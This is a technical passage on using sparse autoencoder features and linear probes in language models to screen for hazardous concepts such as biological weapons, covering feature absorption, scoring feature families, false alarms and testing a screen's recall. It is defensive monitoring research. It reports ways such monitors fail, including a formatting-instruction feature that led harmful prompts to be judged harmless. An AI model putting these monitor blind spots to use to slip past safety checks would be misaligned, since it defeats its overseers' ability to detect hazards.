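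In Gemma 2 2B, the final graph had 30,720 features. About 65% were isolated, and 7,091 had at least one parent. Of those, 1,670 had two or three. One feature fired on references to the appellant in a lawsuit. Its three parents fired on appeals courts, on the words "appeal" and "appellant", and on the parties to a case. All three parents fired together on 448 tokens, and the child fired on 442 of these, out of 484 tokens in total. The child fired on at most 38% of any one parent's tokens, so no single parent came close to identifying it.

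The appellant feature thus does little more than indicate that its parents occur together. In a model that has no separate direction for biological weapons, a feature for them could similarly indicate that pathogens and weapons occur together. Finding a feature with more than one parent therefore does not prove that a hazardous concept is fragmented rather than composite.

The medical technique is a harder case than the appellant, because its two parents apply to different uses of it. Suppose 95% of its uses are medical and 5% concern weapons. A weapons feature would fire on about 5% of the child's tokens, far below the 40% that the first condition requires. The graph would list medicine as the only parent, just as a tree would. By the strict definition this is correct, since the technique can appear without weapons. An auditor who wants such features in the hazard family needs a looser link.

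With one parent and steady activations, the second condition requires the cosine between the two decoders to exceed half the ratio of the parent's activation to the child's. Perfectly separate features with perpendicular decoders fail this condition, and a completely absorbed pair fails the first. The method can therefore only link features that overlap in direction and fire together, as in partial absorption.

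For the pairs it does link, the graph provides a way to undo absorption. Shen and colleagues split the child's decoder into a multiple δ of the parent's decoder and a remainder r, then move the parent's part back:

z_c d_c + z_p d_p = z_c r + (z_p + δz_c) d_p

Here z_c and z_p are the activations of the two features. The reconstruction stays the same, but the parent feature now fires at its full strength. Applying this correction once to a fully trained SAE lowered the standard absorption score from 42% to 28%, with almost no change in reconstruction or sparsity.

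Shen and colleagues then tested samples of links from several methods. They checked on new text whether the parent features predicted the child feature and whether the child added anything. They also used a language model to judge whether the features' labels made sense as parents and child.

| Method | One parent, sensible labels | Several parents, sensible labels | Passed all three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
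| Adaptive graph SAE | 77% | 75% | 70% |
| Ordinary SAEs, grouped afterwards | 69% | 58% | 41% |
| Matryoshka SAE, grouped afterwards | 30% | 35% | 25% |
| Tree SAE | 23% | not applicable | 19% |

The first two checks resemble the conditions that shape the adaptive graph, so the judgement of labels is the fairer comparison. On that check, the adaptive graph's lead over ordinary SAEs is much smaller for single parents. The Tree SAE's poor result contrasts with the coherent families that Cao and colleagues report, but the model, tests and implementation all differ.

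The result for ordinary SAEs may also be too low. Shen and colleagues grouped those SAEs' features by how similarly their activations vary while the child feature fires, scaled by the features' highest activations. Cao and colleagues compared four versions of this measure on Tree SAEs and found that this one did worst, while recording only whether each feature fires did best. On a fixed dictionary, judging whole sets of parents instead of single links also raised the share of multi-parent relations that held up on new text from 35% to 66%.

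### Grouping the features of an ordinary dictionary

An auditor with an ordinary dictionary can combine these methods without using the hazard direction, so errors in that direction cannot affect which features are assigned to a family. The auditor can also test the family fairly against the direction later, having not chosen its members for their alignment with it. No published study appears to have tested the following combination, so its thresholds are only starting points.

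1. Run the model on a large sample of ordinary text, with extra text from broad fields such as biology, medicine and military history. Record the tokens on which each feature fires, and also the passages of a few hundred words.
2. Set aside features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, which would become everyone's parent. Also set aside those that fire fewer than 20 times, but keep a list of them to read separately.
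3. Link a parent to a child if the parent fires on at least 90% of the child's tokens.
4. Also link them if the parent fires somewhere in at least half of the child's passages, and at least ten times as often as in passages generally, even if the two never share a token.
5. For each link, take the difference between the average activation where the child fires and the average elsewhere. Keep the link only if the parent's decoder is closer to this direction than the decoders of nearly all features with a similar firing rate.
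6. Treat each parent and everything linked below it as a family, and let a feature belong to several families. Among features with no parent, group those that often share passages.
7. Repeat the measurements on new text, and discard families that are no more coherent than random groups of the same size and similar firing rates.

The fourth step is meant to catch absorption. Suppose a feature for one pathogen has absorbed the general feature for biological weapons and fires in 1,000 passages. The general feature never fires on the pathogen's name, but it fires elsewhere in 700 of those passages, compared with one in a thousand passages overall. Counting by passage therefore reveals a very strong connection that counting by token would miss. This step would fail for "short" and "starts with S" because nearly every passage contains a word that begins with S.

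Shared passages also produce false members. Texts about biological weapons often discuss vaccines, public health and international law, so features for those subjects could pass the fourth step. The fifth step should remove many of them, but not those whose directions overlap with the parent's. If about 31% of links are wrong, as in the single-parent sample from ordinary SAEs, a family of 20 linked features would include about six that don't belong.

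The auditor is most likely to miss rare features. If a feature fires once in ten million tokens, the auditor needs about 200 million tokens of ordinary text to see it fire 20 times. Adding text from the relevant field reduces this number, but only if the auditor guesses the field correctly. Dual-use features may also end up only in a medical family, since most of their passages are medical. The auditor can partly correct for this by repeating the fourth step on military texts alone.

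Where splitting has removed the parent feature, the sixth step can group the narrow features only by the passages they share. Features for two pathogens that never appear in the same document would remain in separate groups, even if both decoders contain the same general direction. Comparing the families with random groups would not reveal the mistake, because each half of the divided family could still be coherent.

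## Scoring a family of features together

A family of features can align strongly with the hazard direction even when each member aligns weakly. The members share the general direction but differ in their specific parts, so a weighted sum keeps the general direction and averages out much of the specific parts. The table lists four ways to score a family F.

| Score | Formula | What the auditor needs |
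|---|---|---|
| Joint alignment | ‖P_F h‖ | decoder directions and h |
| Summed contribution | Σ fᵢ(dᵢ·h) | h and a text |
| k-sparse probe | σ(b + Σ wᵢfᵢ), with at most k non-zero weights | labelled texts |
| Maximum activation | max (fᵢ / sᵢ) | a text |

The sums and the maximum run over the members of F. P_F h is the projection of h onto the span of the members' decoder directions, σ is the logistic function, and sᵢ is the usual strength of feature i when it fires. Joint alignment describes the dictionary, while the other three scores apply to one token. An auditor can use the highest token score as the score for a whole text.

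### Joint alignment

The length of the projection equals the cosine between h and the best weighted sum of the family's decoder directions. If those directions are the columns of a matrix D, and none of them is redundant, the length is

‖P_F h‖ = √(hᵀD(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀh)

For a family of one, this is the size of the feature's ordinary alignment.

Suppose that h is the parent direction p, and that m children have decoders along p + αr₁, …, p + αrₘ. The r's have length 1 and are perpendicular to p and to one another. By symmetry, the best sum gives every child the same weight, so it points along the average:

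p + (α/m)(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)

The sum of the r's has length √m, so the specific part of the average has length α/√m, and the joint alignment is

1 / √(1 + α²/m)

With α = 8, one child scores 0.12, a family of sixteen scores 0.45 and a family of sixty-four scores 0.71. A screen with a threshold of 0.3 would miss every child scored alone but flag any family of seven or more.

If the children have different values of α, the best sum gives more weight to those with a smaller α. The joint alignment becomes √(S/(1 + S)), where S is the sum of 1/αᵢ² over the family. A general feature with α = 1 therefore adds as much to S as 64 fragments with α = 8.

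Pooling averages out only what differs between members. If every child also contained a general biology direction, twice as long as p and perpendicular to it, the 64 children together would score 0.41 instead of 0.71. Adding more children could not raise the score above 0.45, because the pooled direction would still be more about biology than about weapons.

Joint alignment can also be misleadingly high, because the best sum may subtract one feature from another. For example, a family might have one feature along an unrelated direction c and another along c + 0.1p. Their difference points along p, so the family scores 1, even though neither feature has an alignment above 0.10. An SAE can't produce this difference, because feature activations are never negative. Restricting the sum to non-negative weights lowers this family's score to 0.10 and doesn't change the score in the example with 64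 children.

### How pooling creates false alarms

A larger family spans more of the space, so it captures more of any direction, including h. In n dimensions, the squared components of h along n perpendicular axes add up to 1. If a family of m features has random directions, each axis has an equal share on average, so the m axes that span the family capture m/n of the total. Its joint alignment with h is therefore about √(m/n). For 64 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, this is √(1/36) ≈ 0.17, which is higher than the score of a single true fragment. A family of about 210 random features would pass a threshold of 0.3.

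An auditor can correct for size in the same way that statisticians adjust the fit of a regression for the number of variables:

adjusted score² = (score² − m/n) / (1 − m/n)

Suppose a family contains 48 unrelated features and 16 fragments with α = 8. Its joint alignment is about 0.47, slightly more than the 0.45 for the fragments alone. After the correction, the full family and the fragments alone both score 0.44.

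The correction fails if the auditor chose the members for their alignment with h. Suppose the auditor takes the 64 best-aligned features from a dictionary of 16,384 random directions. These are the top 1/256. Cosines with h are approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1/48, so the cut-off is 2.66 standard deviations, or a cosine of 0.055. For a normal variable, the average square above a cut-off t is

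1 + tφ(t)/q

where φ is the normal density and q is the fraction above the cut-off. Here this gives 8.9, so the average squared cosine is 8.9/2,304 = 0.0039. For small cosines, 1/α² is almost equal to the squared cosine, so S is about 64 × 0.0039 = 0.25 and the joint alignment is √(0.25/1.25) = 0.45. The random features score as high as 16 true fragments.

| Family size | True fragments (α = 8) | Random features | Best-aligned of 16,384 random features |
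|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

Real dictionaries could give worse false alarms. If the decoder directions and h all lay in a 500-dimensional subspace, 64 random features would score 0.36. The 64 features best aligned with h would score more than 0.7, about the same as a true family.

The safest course is therefore to form families without using h, for example from co-activation or shared passages. An auditor who uses h must select comparison families the same way. One method is to compute directions for several harmless subjects, take the 64 features best aligned with each direction, and measure their joint alignment with it. If the hazard family scores no higher than these families, its score is not evidence that the dictionary has spread a hazardous concept over those features.

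Families formed without h also need to be compared with random families. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues compared their results on new families with 500 sets of randomly assigned members, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.002. Both main results reached that minimum, but a secondary result had a p-value of 0.108, which shows that this comparison can reveal a weak measure. If an auditor tested 5,000 families separately, about ten would reach 0.002 by chance, so the auditor would need many more random draws.

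Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their random groups did not match the real ones in word frequency, decoder length and vocabulary simultaneously. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model with sparse autoencoders* (2026), a study of a physics model, compares sets of features with others that fire about as often. It also excludes features so active that removing them damages the reconstruction overall. An auditor could choose random families to compare with the hazard family in the same way.

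### Scoring individual texts

Unlike joint alignment, the summed contribution can show whether any member of the family fires, because it is the family's part of the decomposition of x·h. It also works well under partial absorption, because the child feature supplies the part of the parent direction that the parent feature leaves out.

If the family contained the whole dictionary, the summed contribution would equal x·h apart from the bias and the reconstruction error, and the auditor could skip the SAE. A smaller family can help by leaving out noise. Suppose a text activates 100 unrelated features, each at a strength of 8 and with random alignment to h. Their combined contribution typically has a size of 8 × √100 / 48 = 1.7, more than the 1 that a hazard fragment adds. If only three of those features belong to the family, the noise falls to 0.3. But a probe trained by logistic regression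 can also learn to ignore such noise, without a dictionary.

The summed contribution depends on h, so any error in h affects the sum. A k-sparse probe avoids this by learning its weights from labelled texts, but a feature that never fires in those texts gets a weight of zero. Suppose 64 fragments each cover one subtopic and an equal share of the hazard. Even if the labelled texts represent all 64 subtopics, a probe with k = 16 can detect only a quarter of the hazardous texts. Raising k to 64 removes that limit, but if the labelled texts cover only ten subtopics, the probe will miss the other 54 whatever k is.

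Maximum activation requires neither h nor labels once the auditor has a family. Dividing by sᵢ stops features with large activations from dominating. But one member firing strongly on a harmless text is enough to raise a false alarm. If each of 64 members fires strongly on one harmless text in a thousand, independently of the others, the family raises a false alarm on 6.2% of harmless texts. The score also ignores combinations of members, so it suits a fragmented concept better than a composite one.

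For comparison, take a family of 64 fragments with α = 8 and one public-health feature with the same geometry. Suppose each text activates one member, every sᵢ is 8.06, and the probe's training texts cover ten hazardous subtopics and public health.

| Text | Summed contribution | Maximum activation | k-sparse probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, subtopic in the labelled texts | 1 | 1 | high |
| Hazardous, subtopic not in the labelled texts | 1 | 1 | low |
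| Public-health article | 1 | 1 | low |

Only the probe clears the public-health article, and only the other two scores catch the unfamiliar hazard.

The most relevant evidence on k-sparse probes comes from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's safety training), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. A linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, with a ROC AUC above 0.999 even on the new prompts. The best single feature could not fit the training prompts. A probe on about 20 features could, and it did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed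 only about half of this gap.

Pooling helped a great deal but did not match a method that doesn't use features. Some of the information was missing from the dictionary. On the new prompts, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower than one trained on the original activations, and no family can recover what the reconstruction leaves out. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts. A subject such as biological weapons may be easier to detect. Smith and colleagues chose features from the whole dictionary by how well they fit the labels, so the experiment does not test families formed in advance. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which compares probes on many datasets, also finds that adding SAE features to simpler methods gives no consistent improvement.

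*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) supports combining tokens by looking at the strongest activations. With SAE features, detectors based on these activations did better than the alternatives on text and about as well on images. Smith and colleagues found that using the strongest activations had only a small advantage over reading one fixed token. They suggest that the model gathers information about harm at the token that ends the user's turn, which would leave little to gain from searching the rest of the prompt.

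An auditor may also want to score a whole collection of texts, such as a week of conversations. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, compares two collections by how often each feature fires. If feature i fires with probability a in one and b in the other, its score is

H((a + b)/2) − ½H(a) − ½H(b)

where H(a) = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a). The score is zero when the two rates are equal. Summed over a hazard family, it could reveal a change too small to notice in any one text. But it also rises if the members fire less often than usual, and it counts near-duplicate features twice. Morise developed the measure mainly to steer a model towards particular kinds of question, and did not test it as a hazard monitor.

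### Harmless members of a hazard family

A public health feature can belong to the family on geometric grounds, because the model may represent natural and deliberate disease outbreaks similarly. Pooling the features then makes false alarms more likely on the harmless texts that most resemble hazardous ones.

The first remedy is to compute h using harmless texts closer in topic to the hazardous ones. Suppose hazardous texts express biology and weapons equally, along perpendicular directions. If the harmless texts are casual chat, the difference of means contains both directions, and a pure biology feature has an alignment of 0.71. If the harmless texts are about public health, biology cancels out and the same feature has an alignment of zero. The new direction might also give a low score to hazardous features that mostly concern biology, so it is useful to compute both versions of h.

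A second approach is to check which texts each feature in the family fires on. Ashuach and colleagues sorted features into three groups by how often they fired on virology papers and on general biology. The virology features mostly concerned pathogens and disease transmission, while the general biology features included anatomy and research methods. The third group fired often on both and mainly responded to formatting and sentence structure. An auditor could discard this third group and treat the general biology features as harmless. Features that fire on neither set would form a fourth group, which deserves a closer look because it would include any feature for an unfamiliar subtopic.

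Some features in a family may represent the model's caution. *DANGERLENS* (2026) separates harmful goals and practical content from recognition of a hazard and safety control. It examines eight types of hazard in three sizes of Qwen1.5, without using SAE features. In an audit of 700 pairs of prompts and candidate terms, reviewers confirmed 97.3% of the terms marked as explicitly hazardous. A family monitor needs to separate these categories too, or it could raise an alarm because the model has recognised a dangerous request and is about to refuse it.

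People can also remove features from the family by judgement when no labelled texts isolate the harmless subject. Sam Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, argues in a comment on Smith and colleagues' results that sparse probing is a poor test of this use of features. He says a fairer test would let people allow or exclude features according to what they represent. In earlier work, he and his colleagues removed gender features from a classifier of professions without any data that separated gender from profession. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well there, so the task was easier than it had seemed. People judging a hazard family would rely partly on feature labels, which can mislead, as Ashuach and colleagues found with the "flower" feature.

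### Tracing a flagged family to its features

When a text triggers an alarm, the auditor can rank the family's members by their contributions to the sum, fᵢ(dᵢ·h). In the example with 64 fragments, one member would account for the whole score. If the same harmless member ranks first for many alarms, removing it may prevent most of the false alarms.

The joint alignment also breaks down by member. Let β = (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀh be the weights of the best sum. Then

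‖P_F h‖² = β₁(d₁·h) + β₂(d₂·h) + … + βₘ(dₘ·h)

In the example, the squared joint alignment is 0.5, and each of the 64 fragments contributes 1/64 of it. Unrelated members contribute almost nothing. Large weights of opposite sign indicate a family such as c and c + 0.1p, which aligns with h only when one member is subtracted from the other. When two members have very similar directions, the way their shares are split is arbitrary, so the auditor should add the two shares together.

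Neither list proves that the model uses the features. To test this, the auditor can zero the leading members, individually and together, and check whether the model's output changes, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short". As a control, the auditor should also zero the same number of other features with similar firing rates.

Tracing can also expose a fault in a probe. Studying prompts about biological weapons, Bricken and colleagues found a feature that responded to instructions for formatting an academic paper, yet counted strongly towards a harmless verdict. It was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, mostly harmless ones. The researchers added each of three such instructions separately to 300 harmful prompts, making 900 new prompts. The feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier both judged almost all of these harmless. Phrases found by inspecting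 the raw-activation classifier had much less effect. Retraining without the feature lowered accuracy on most of the test datasets, because they contained the same misleading pattern, so an auditor relying only on test accuracy would have kept the feature.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a more formal check, a statistical method called knockoffs. The method gives each feature an artificial copy that has similar correlations with the other features but no link to the label. It then selects the features that are clearly more useful than their copies, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. The study applied it to 512 features of a model with 70 million parameters, and the leading features concerned sentiment. The method would remove features that predict the label only by chance, but it would probably keep the formatting feature, because that feature's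 link to the labels was real.

### What the nearest tested methods suggest

No published study appears to have screened a dictionary for a hazardous subject by scoring predefined families of features. The closest experiments mostly pool features to steer a model's behaviour by adding directions to its activations.

Yeon and colleagues steer with a weighted bank of decoder directions. They score each direction on three criteria: how smoothly it varies over neurons that tend to be active together, how much it helps predict harmfulness, and how much it reduces harmful answers without causing needless refusals. The score is the geometric mean of the three, so a direction must do reasonably well on all of them. They keep the highest-scoring directions that together account for 95% of the total score. This leaves about 5,200 directions from several layers, or 2% of the pool.

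The results below are for Llama 3 8B and show the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, in percentage points.

| Method | JailbreakBench | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, probe only | 36.8 | 36.7 | 33.2 |
| Ordinary SAE with a bank | 58.8 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| Graph-regularised SAE with a bank | 78.9 | 74.1 | 77.3 |

The 20.1-point gain on JailbreakBench is the difference between two banks' scores, so it measures the benefit of the graph penalty rather than of pooling. That benefit seems to depend on real relationships between neurons. In a separate comparison, a random graph scored 60.1 and no graph 53.6, while every graph based on actual activations scored above 80. Yeon and colleagues also report that a single direction performed much worse than the full bank, which is more direct evidence for pooling.

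The method in the first row is closest to a screen. It uses a probe on the SAE's features to classify each prompt and refuses prompts that score above a threshold, without steering. Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe prompts, scored 56.0 on JailbreakBench when it checked only the prompt. Pooling many features was therefore not enough to make a good detector here. The SAEs also took as input the activation averaged over the whole prompt, which would dilute a hazard mentioned in only a few words.

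A screen could likewise use several criteria for membership, requiring that a feature help to predict the hazard and that zeroing it affect the model's output. It should not adopt the third criterion unchanged, because a feature can represent biological weapons without helping to make the model refuse.

Steering methods usually rank features by how differently they behave on two sets of texts and keep the top k, which can leave out some pieces of a split concept. To address this, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, keep fewer top-ranked features and fill the remaining places with their neighbours, the features in a larger ranked pool with the most similar decoder directions. They reduce each neighbour's strength in proportion to its similarity to the nearest top-ranked feature.

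Adding this step to four selection methods, on three tasks and two models, raised the success rate in all 24 cases, by up to 4.5 percentage points but usually by less than two. The rate also rose in 11 of 12 cases on Gemma 3 12B. For reducing toxic language with Gemma 2 2B, true neighbours did better than random features from the same pool by 2 to 6 points. Selecting ten times as many features also did worse than using neighbours. Which features are in the family therefore matters more than how many there are, and randomly chosen members are a useful control for steering as well as for screening.

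Their neighbours also show the limits of decoder similarity. Liu and colleagues treat a cosine above 0.24 as very unlikely to arise by chance in this dictionary. This is cautious, because the closest pair among 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.13. Yet a feature for anger had sensible neighbours (profanity and negative emotion) at about 0.2, while a feature for differing values in relationships had a neighbour for programming errors at 0.44. A neighbour search would also miss fragments with α = 8, which are almost perpendicular to one another. An auditor could use the search to add close variants of known hazard features, but not to assemble a family whose members share only the general direction.

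Another approach, used in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), groups texts by their active features, on the idea that a few features may be enough to describe each group of similar texts. This could help with a hazard whose special cases have little in common. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* trains features in groups of six, so the auditor could compute the joint alignment of each group without forming families first. With 12,288 features and an L0 of 240 on GPT-2, these SAEs had a first-letter absorption rate of 14.8%, only slightly below the 15.4% for plain TopK but far below the 35.8% for the Matryoshka SAE and 35.9% for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE did much worse here than in Bussmann and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B.

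### A proposed screening procedure

The following procedure combines these ideas. It is a proposal, and its thresholds would need testing on each model.

1. Form families without h, using one set of texts. Keep other texts aside for the later steps.
2. Compute each family's joint alignment with h, allowing only non-negative weights. Do the same for at least 100,000 random families of matching size and firing rates, and flag a family if fewer than one in 10,000 of them score as high. With 5,000 families, this should produce less than one false alarm by chance.
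3. Repeat the second step with directions for related harmless subjects, such as public health. If a family aligns as well with one of these as with the hazard, treat it as a family for the broader field and look for a narrower group within it.
4. Examine the members that supply most of the joint alignment. Compare how often they fire on hazardous and related harmless texts, read examples, and mark each member as hazardous, harmless or uncertain.
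5. For monitoring, calculate both the summed contribution and the maximum activation over the hazardous and uncertain members. Set each threshold on ordinary text from the relevant fields, so that the two together stay within an acceptable rate of false alarms.
6. Train an ordinary linear probe on the same labelled texts and compare it with the family scores on new subtopics.

Smith and colleagues' results suggest that the linear probe will often perform better in the last comparison. When it does, the auditor should use the probe to raise alarms and the family to explain them. The family might still detect a subtopic that the probe misses, if the labelled texts left that subtopic out and the auditor found its feature another way.

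## Testing whether a screen misses features

An auditor can check flagged features by reading the texts on which they fire. Features the screen missed are harder to find because the auditor doesn't know where to look. To estimate how many there are, the auditor needs a concept whose special cases are already known and a way to tell when the model represents that concept even though no flagged feature fires.

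### Choosing a concept with known members

Researchers can plant such concepts in artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds activations from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions, with some of the concepts arranged in hierarchies. It pairs each SAE feature with the planted concept it matches best, then measures precision (how often the concept is present when the feature fires) and recall (how often the feature fires when the concept is present). These scores are averaged over features, so a concept that no feature matches does not lower them. A test of a screen has to look for the features that match each planted concept instead, and many concepts may have none. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of planted concepts while explaining 71% of the variance.

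Artificial data can't show how a real model represents a rare subject. To study that, an auditor can use a harmless stand-in for the hazard, such as shipwrecks. There are dozens of well-documented wrecks, and texts about ships that never sank make a close comparison. The stand-in should be about as rare as the hazard and share as much vocabulary with related subjects as the hazard does, so music would be too easy a test. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which used labelled photographs of birds, attributes the lack of a feature for purple underparts to their rarity.

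With 40 wrecks, the test could run as follows:

1. Compute h from texts about 20 of the wrecks and matching texts about other ships.
2. Flag every feature whose alignment with h exceeds the threshold.
3. Train a separate reference probe on the raw activations, using texts about all 40 wrecks.
4. Run the model on new texts about the 20 wrecks left out of the first step. Collect those on which the reference probe fires but no flagged feature does.

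The split has to be by wreck and not by text. Otherwise h would contain some of what is specific to each wreck in the test, and the screen would look better than it is. The reference probe can learn from every wreck because it only has to establish that the model represents the concept. The screen's recall is then

recall = texts on which the probe and a flagged feature both fire / texts on which the probe fires

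If neither fires on a text about a wreck, the problem may be in the probe or the model, so the auditor should count such texts separately.

Counting any activation of a flagged feature as a success is too lenient, because under soft absorption the general feature still fires weakly. An auditor could count a text as missed when the flagged features supply less than half of x·h, a measure similar to the absorption score in *SAEBench*. That score excludes absorbing features whose cosine with the probe is below a minimum. A test of a screen should drop this minimum, because its purpose is to find weakly aligned features.

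Some test texts should mix the concept with other subjects. In toy data, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that combining two concepts rarely activated unexpected features but stopped some features from firing that had fired on each concept alone. A test on short, single-subject passages could therefore overestimate the screen's recall.

The number of wrecks matters more than the number of texts, because one absorbing feature can make the screen miss every text about its wreck. If the screen misses a share s of all wrecks, the chance of no misses among n randomly chosen wrecks is (1 − s)ⁿ. A screen that catches all 20 wrecks in a test could still miss up to 14% of all wrecks, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit below 5% takes about 60 wrecks, also with no misses.

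### Finding the features behind a miss

For each missed text, the auditor can rank the active features by their contributions along h and then test the leading ones by ablation, just as when tracing an alarm. For the ablation, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, recommend an edit that preserves the reconstruction error:

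x′ = x + W_dec(f′ − f)

Here f holds the original feature activations and f′ the edited ones.

Repeating the ablation without the feature's component along h, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short", shows whether that component matters to the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest controls such as changing something else by the same amount and replacing the activation with a naturally occurring value instead of zero. Zeroing a feature the model uses may still have no effect if another route carries the same information. The survey also describes the opposite error, in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route the model had not been using.

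Suppose the reference probe fires on 940 test texts and a flagged feature fires on 700 of them, for a recall of 74%. The other 240 might divide like this:

| Main source of the direction | Missed texts | What could catch them |
|---|---|---|
| One unflagged feature | 150 | a lower threshold |
| Several unflagged features | 50 | a score for the whole family |
| The reconstruction error | 40 | a probe on the raw activations |

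These numbers are invented, but an auditor could use a real breakdown to decide whether to adjust the screen, group the features or stop relying on the dictionary. For example, if most misses come from the reconstruction error, neither a lower threshold nor a better family of features will help much.

Auditors who choose features by how well they match the labels need a baseline for chance. In the bird study and a second image dataset, the best matches in untrained SAEs improved as the dictionary grew, because a larger dictionary makes a lucky match more likely. Running the same selection on an untrained SAE of the same size shows how much of the score is luck.

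### How reliably features fire on similar texts

A test with a stand-in concept measures one subject at a time. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured a related property, sensitivity, for thousands of features. A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that activate it. Templeton and colleagues had left open how sensitive the features in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries were.

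For each feature, Tian and colleagues searched 2 million tokens of text and collected 15 short passages that activated it. They gave these passages to GPT-4.1-mini, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature. They left out written descriptions of the features because these were sometimes too general, and including them made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

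They first examined a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features had high sensitivity, but scores ranged from 0 to 1. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. These features looked clear from their examples but did not reliably detect the same kind of text. Sensitivity had almost no correlation with how often a feature fires or with its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour, so neither measure can replace the test.

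The language model may have written poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues mixed 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature they imitated with real examples and texts for unrelated features. Annotators who didn't know which texts were which judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. They judged only one of the 62 unrelated.

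Across 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million, so the share of similar texts that a feature misses roughly doubled. At a fixed size, a higher L0 gave higher sensitivity. Both trends remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often features fire. Sensitivity also fell with size among smaller dictionaries of seven types, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. One of the types was the Matryoshka SAE, so its low absorption rate on first letters doesn't mean its features are reliable in general.

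Absorption would produce this trend, but the study did not test for the cause, and features with sharper boundaries would also reject more near-matches.

These averages probably don't describe hazard features. The study excluded any feature that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, and a feature for a rare hazard could easily fall below that. It also excluded features that often didn't fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Together the filters removed 51% of features in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% in the largest.

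A feature can also have high sensitivity without covering the whole subject. One that fires on every text about a single shipwreck would score 1, because all its examples concern that wreck. The measure can only reveal gaps within what a feature already covers. Auditors can best use it to generate more test texts for a flagged feature, then search those texts for misses in the same way as the shipwreck texts.

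### Using a probe instead

The strongest objection to a feature screen is that an auditor who already has a hazard direction doesn't need to search the dictionary. A linear probe measures that direction in the raw activations, regardless of which features contribute to it, so fragmentation cannot affect the probe. The evidence mostly supports this objection for detecting a known hazard.

In the tests on harmful intent by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the linear probe clearly beat sparse probes on SAE features when the prompts were unfamiliar. Those prompts were meant to be hard and included harmless requests built around harmful-looking text. Without the information that the SAE's reconstruction leaves out, a probe's ROC AUC fell by 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts, or 0.039 after further training on chat data. It fell by only 0.0018 on prompts like those in training, so an auditor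 who tested only familiar prompts would have seen almost no loss.

Partly because of these results, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They did not conclude that SAEs are useless, and they acknowledge that an SAE had helped the winning probe. Only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a feature for question marks was among those that best separated them from the harmful prompts. The team removed this and similar cues before training the final probes.

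Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison, with 113 classification datasets and SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested whether adding SAE probes to several standard methods improves results. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also did not help on average with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and SAE probes often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

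They also examined why Anthropic's study of prompts about biological weapons had favoured SAE features. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, as Anthropic did, raised this to 19.6% on a sample of 60 datasets. The figure dropped to 8.7% when the standard methods could also combine tokens, through a probe that learns which ones to attend to, so much of the apparent advantage came from using more of the prompt.

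One of their failures is a clear case of a missed feature. In a dictionary with about 131,000 features, one feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a ROC AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not fire on the French phrase. Removing less relevant features from the sparse probe helped only a little, so the main problem was the feature itself. An auditor who tested a hazard feature only in English would miss such a gap.

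### Later results on probes and features

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports the opposite result on a different task. The interpretability company trained probes to find personal information in synthetic English and Japanese messages, then tested them on data that included real messages. SAE probes found more of the personal information in the real messages than raw-activation probes did, even those that learn which tokens to attend to. SAE probes did not have this advantage on English-only data. Goodfire was reporting on its own product, and its best SAE probe and best raw-activation probe used different classifiers, but the result shows that raw-activation probes do not always perform better.

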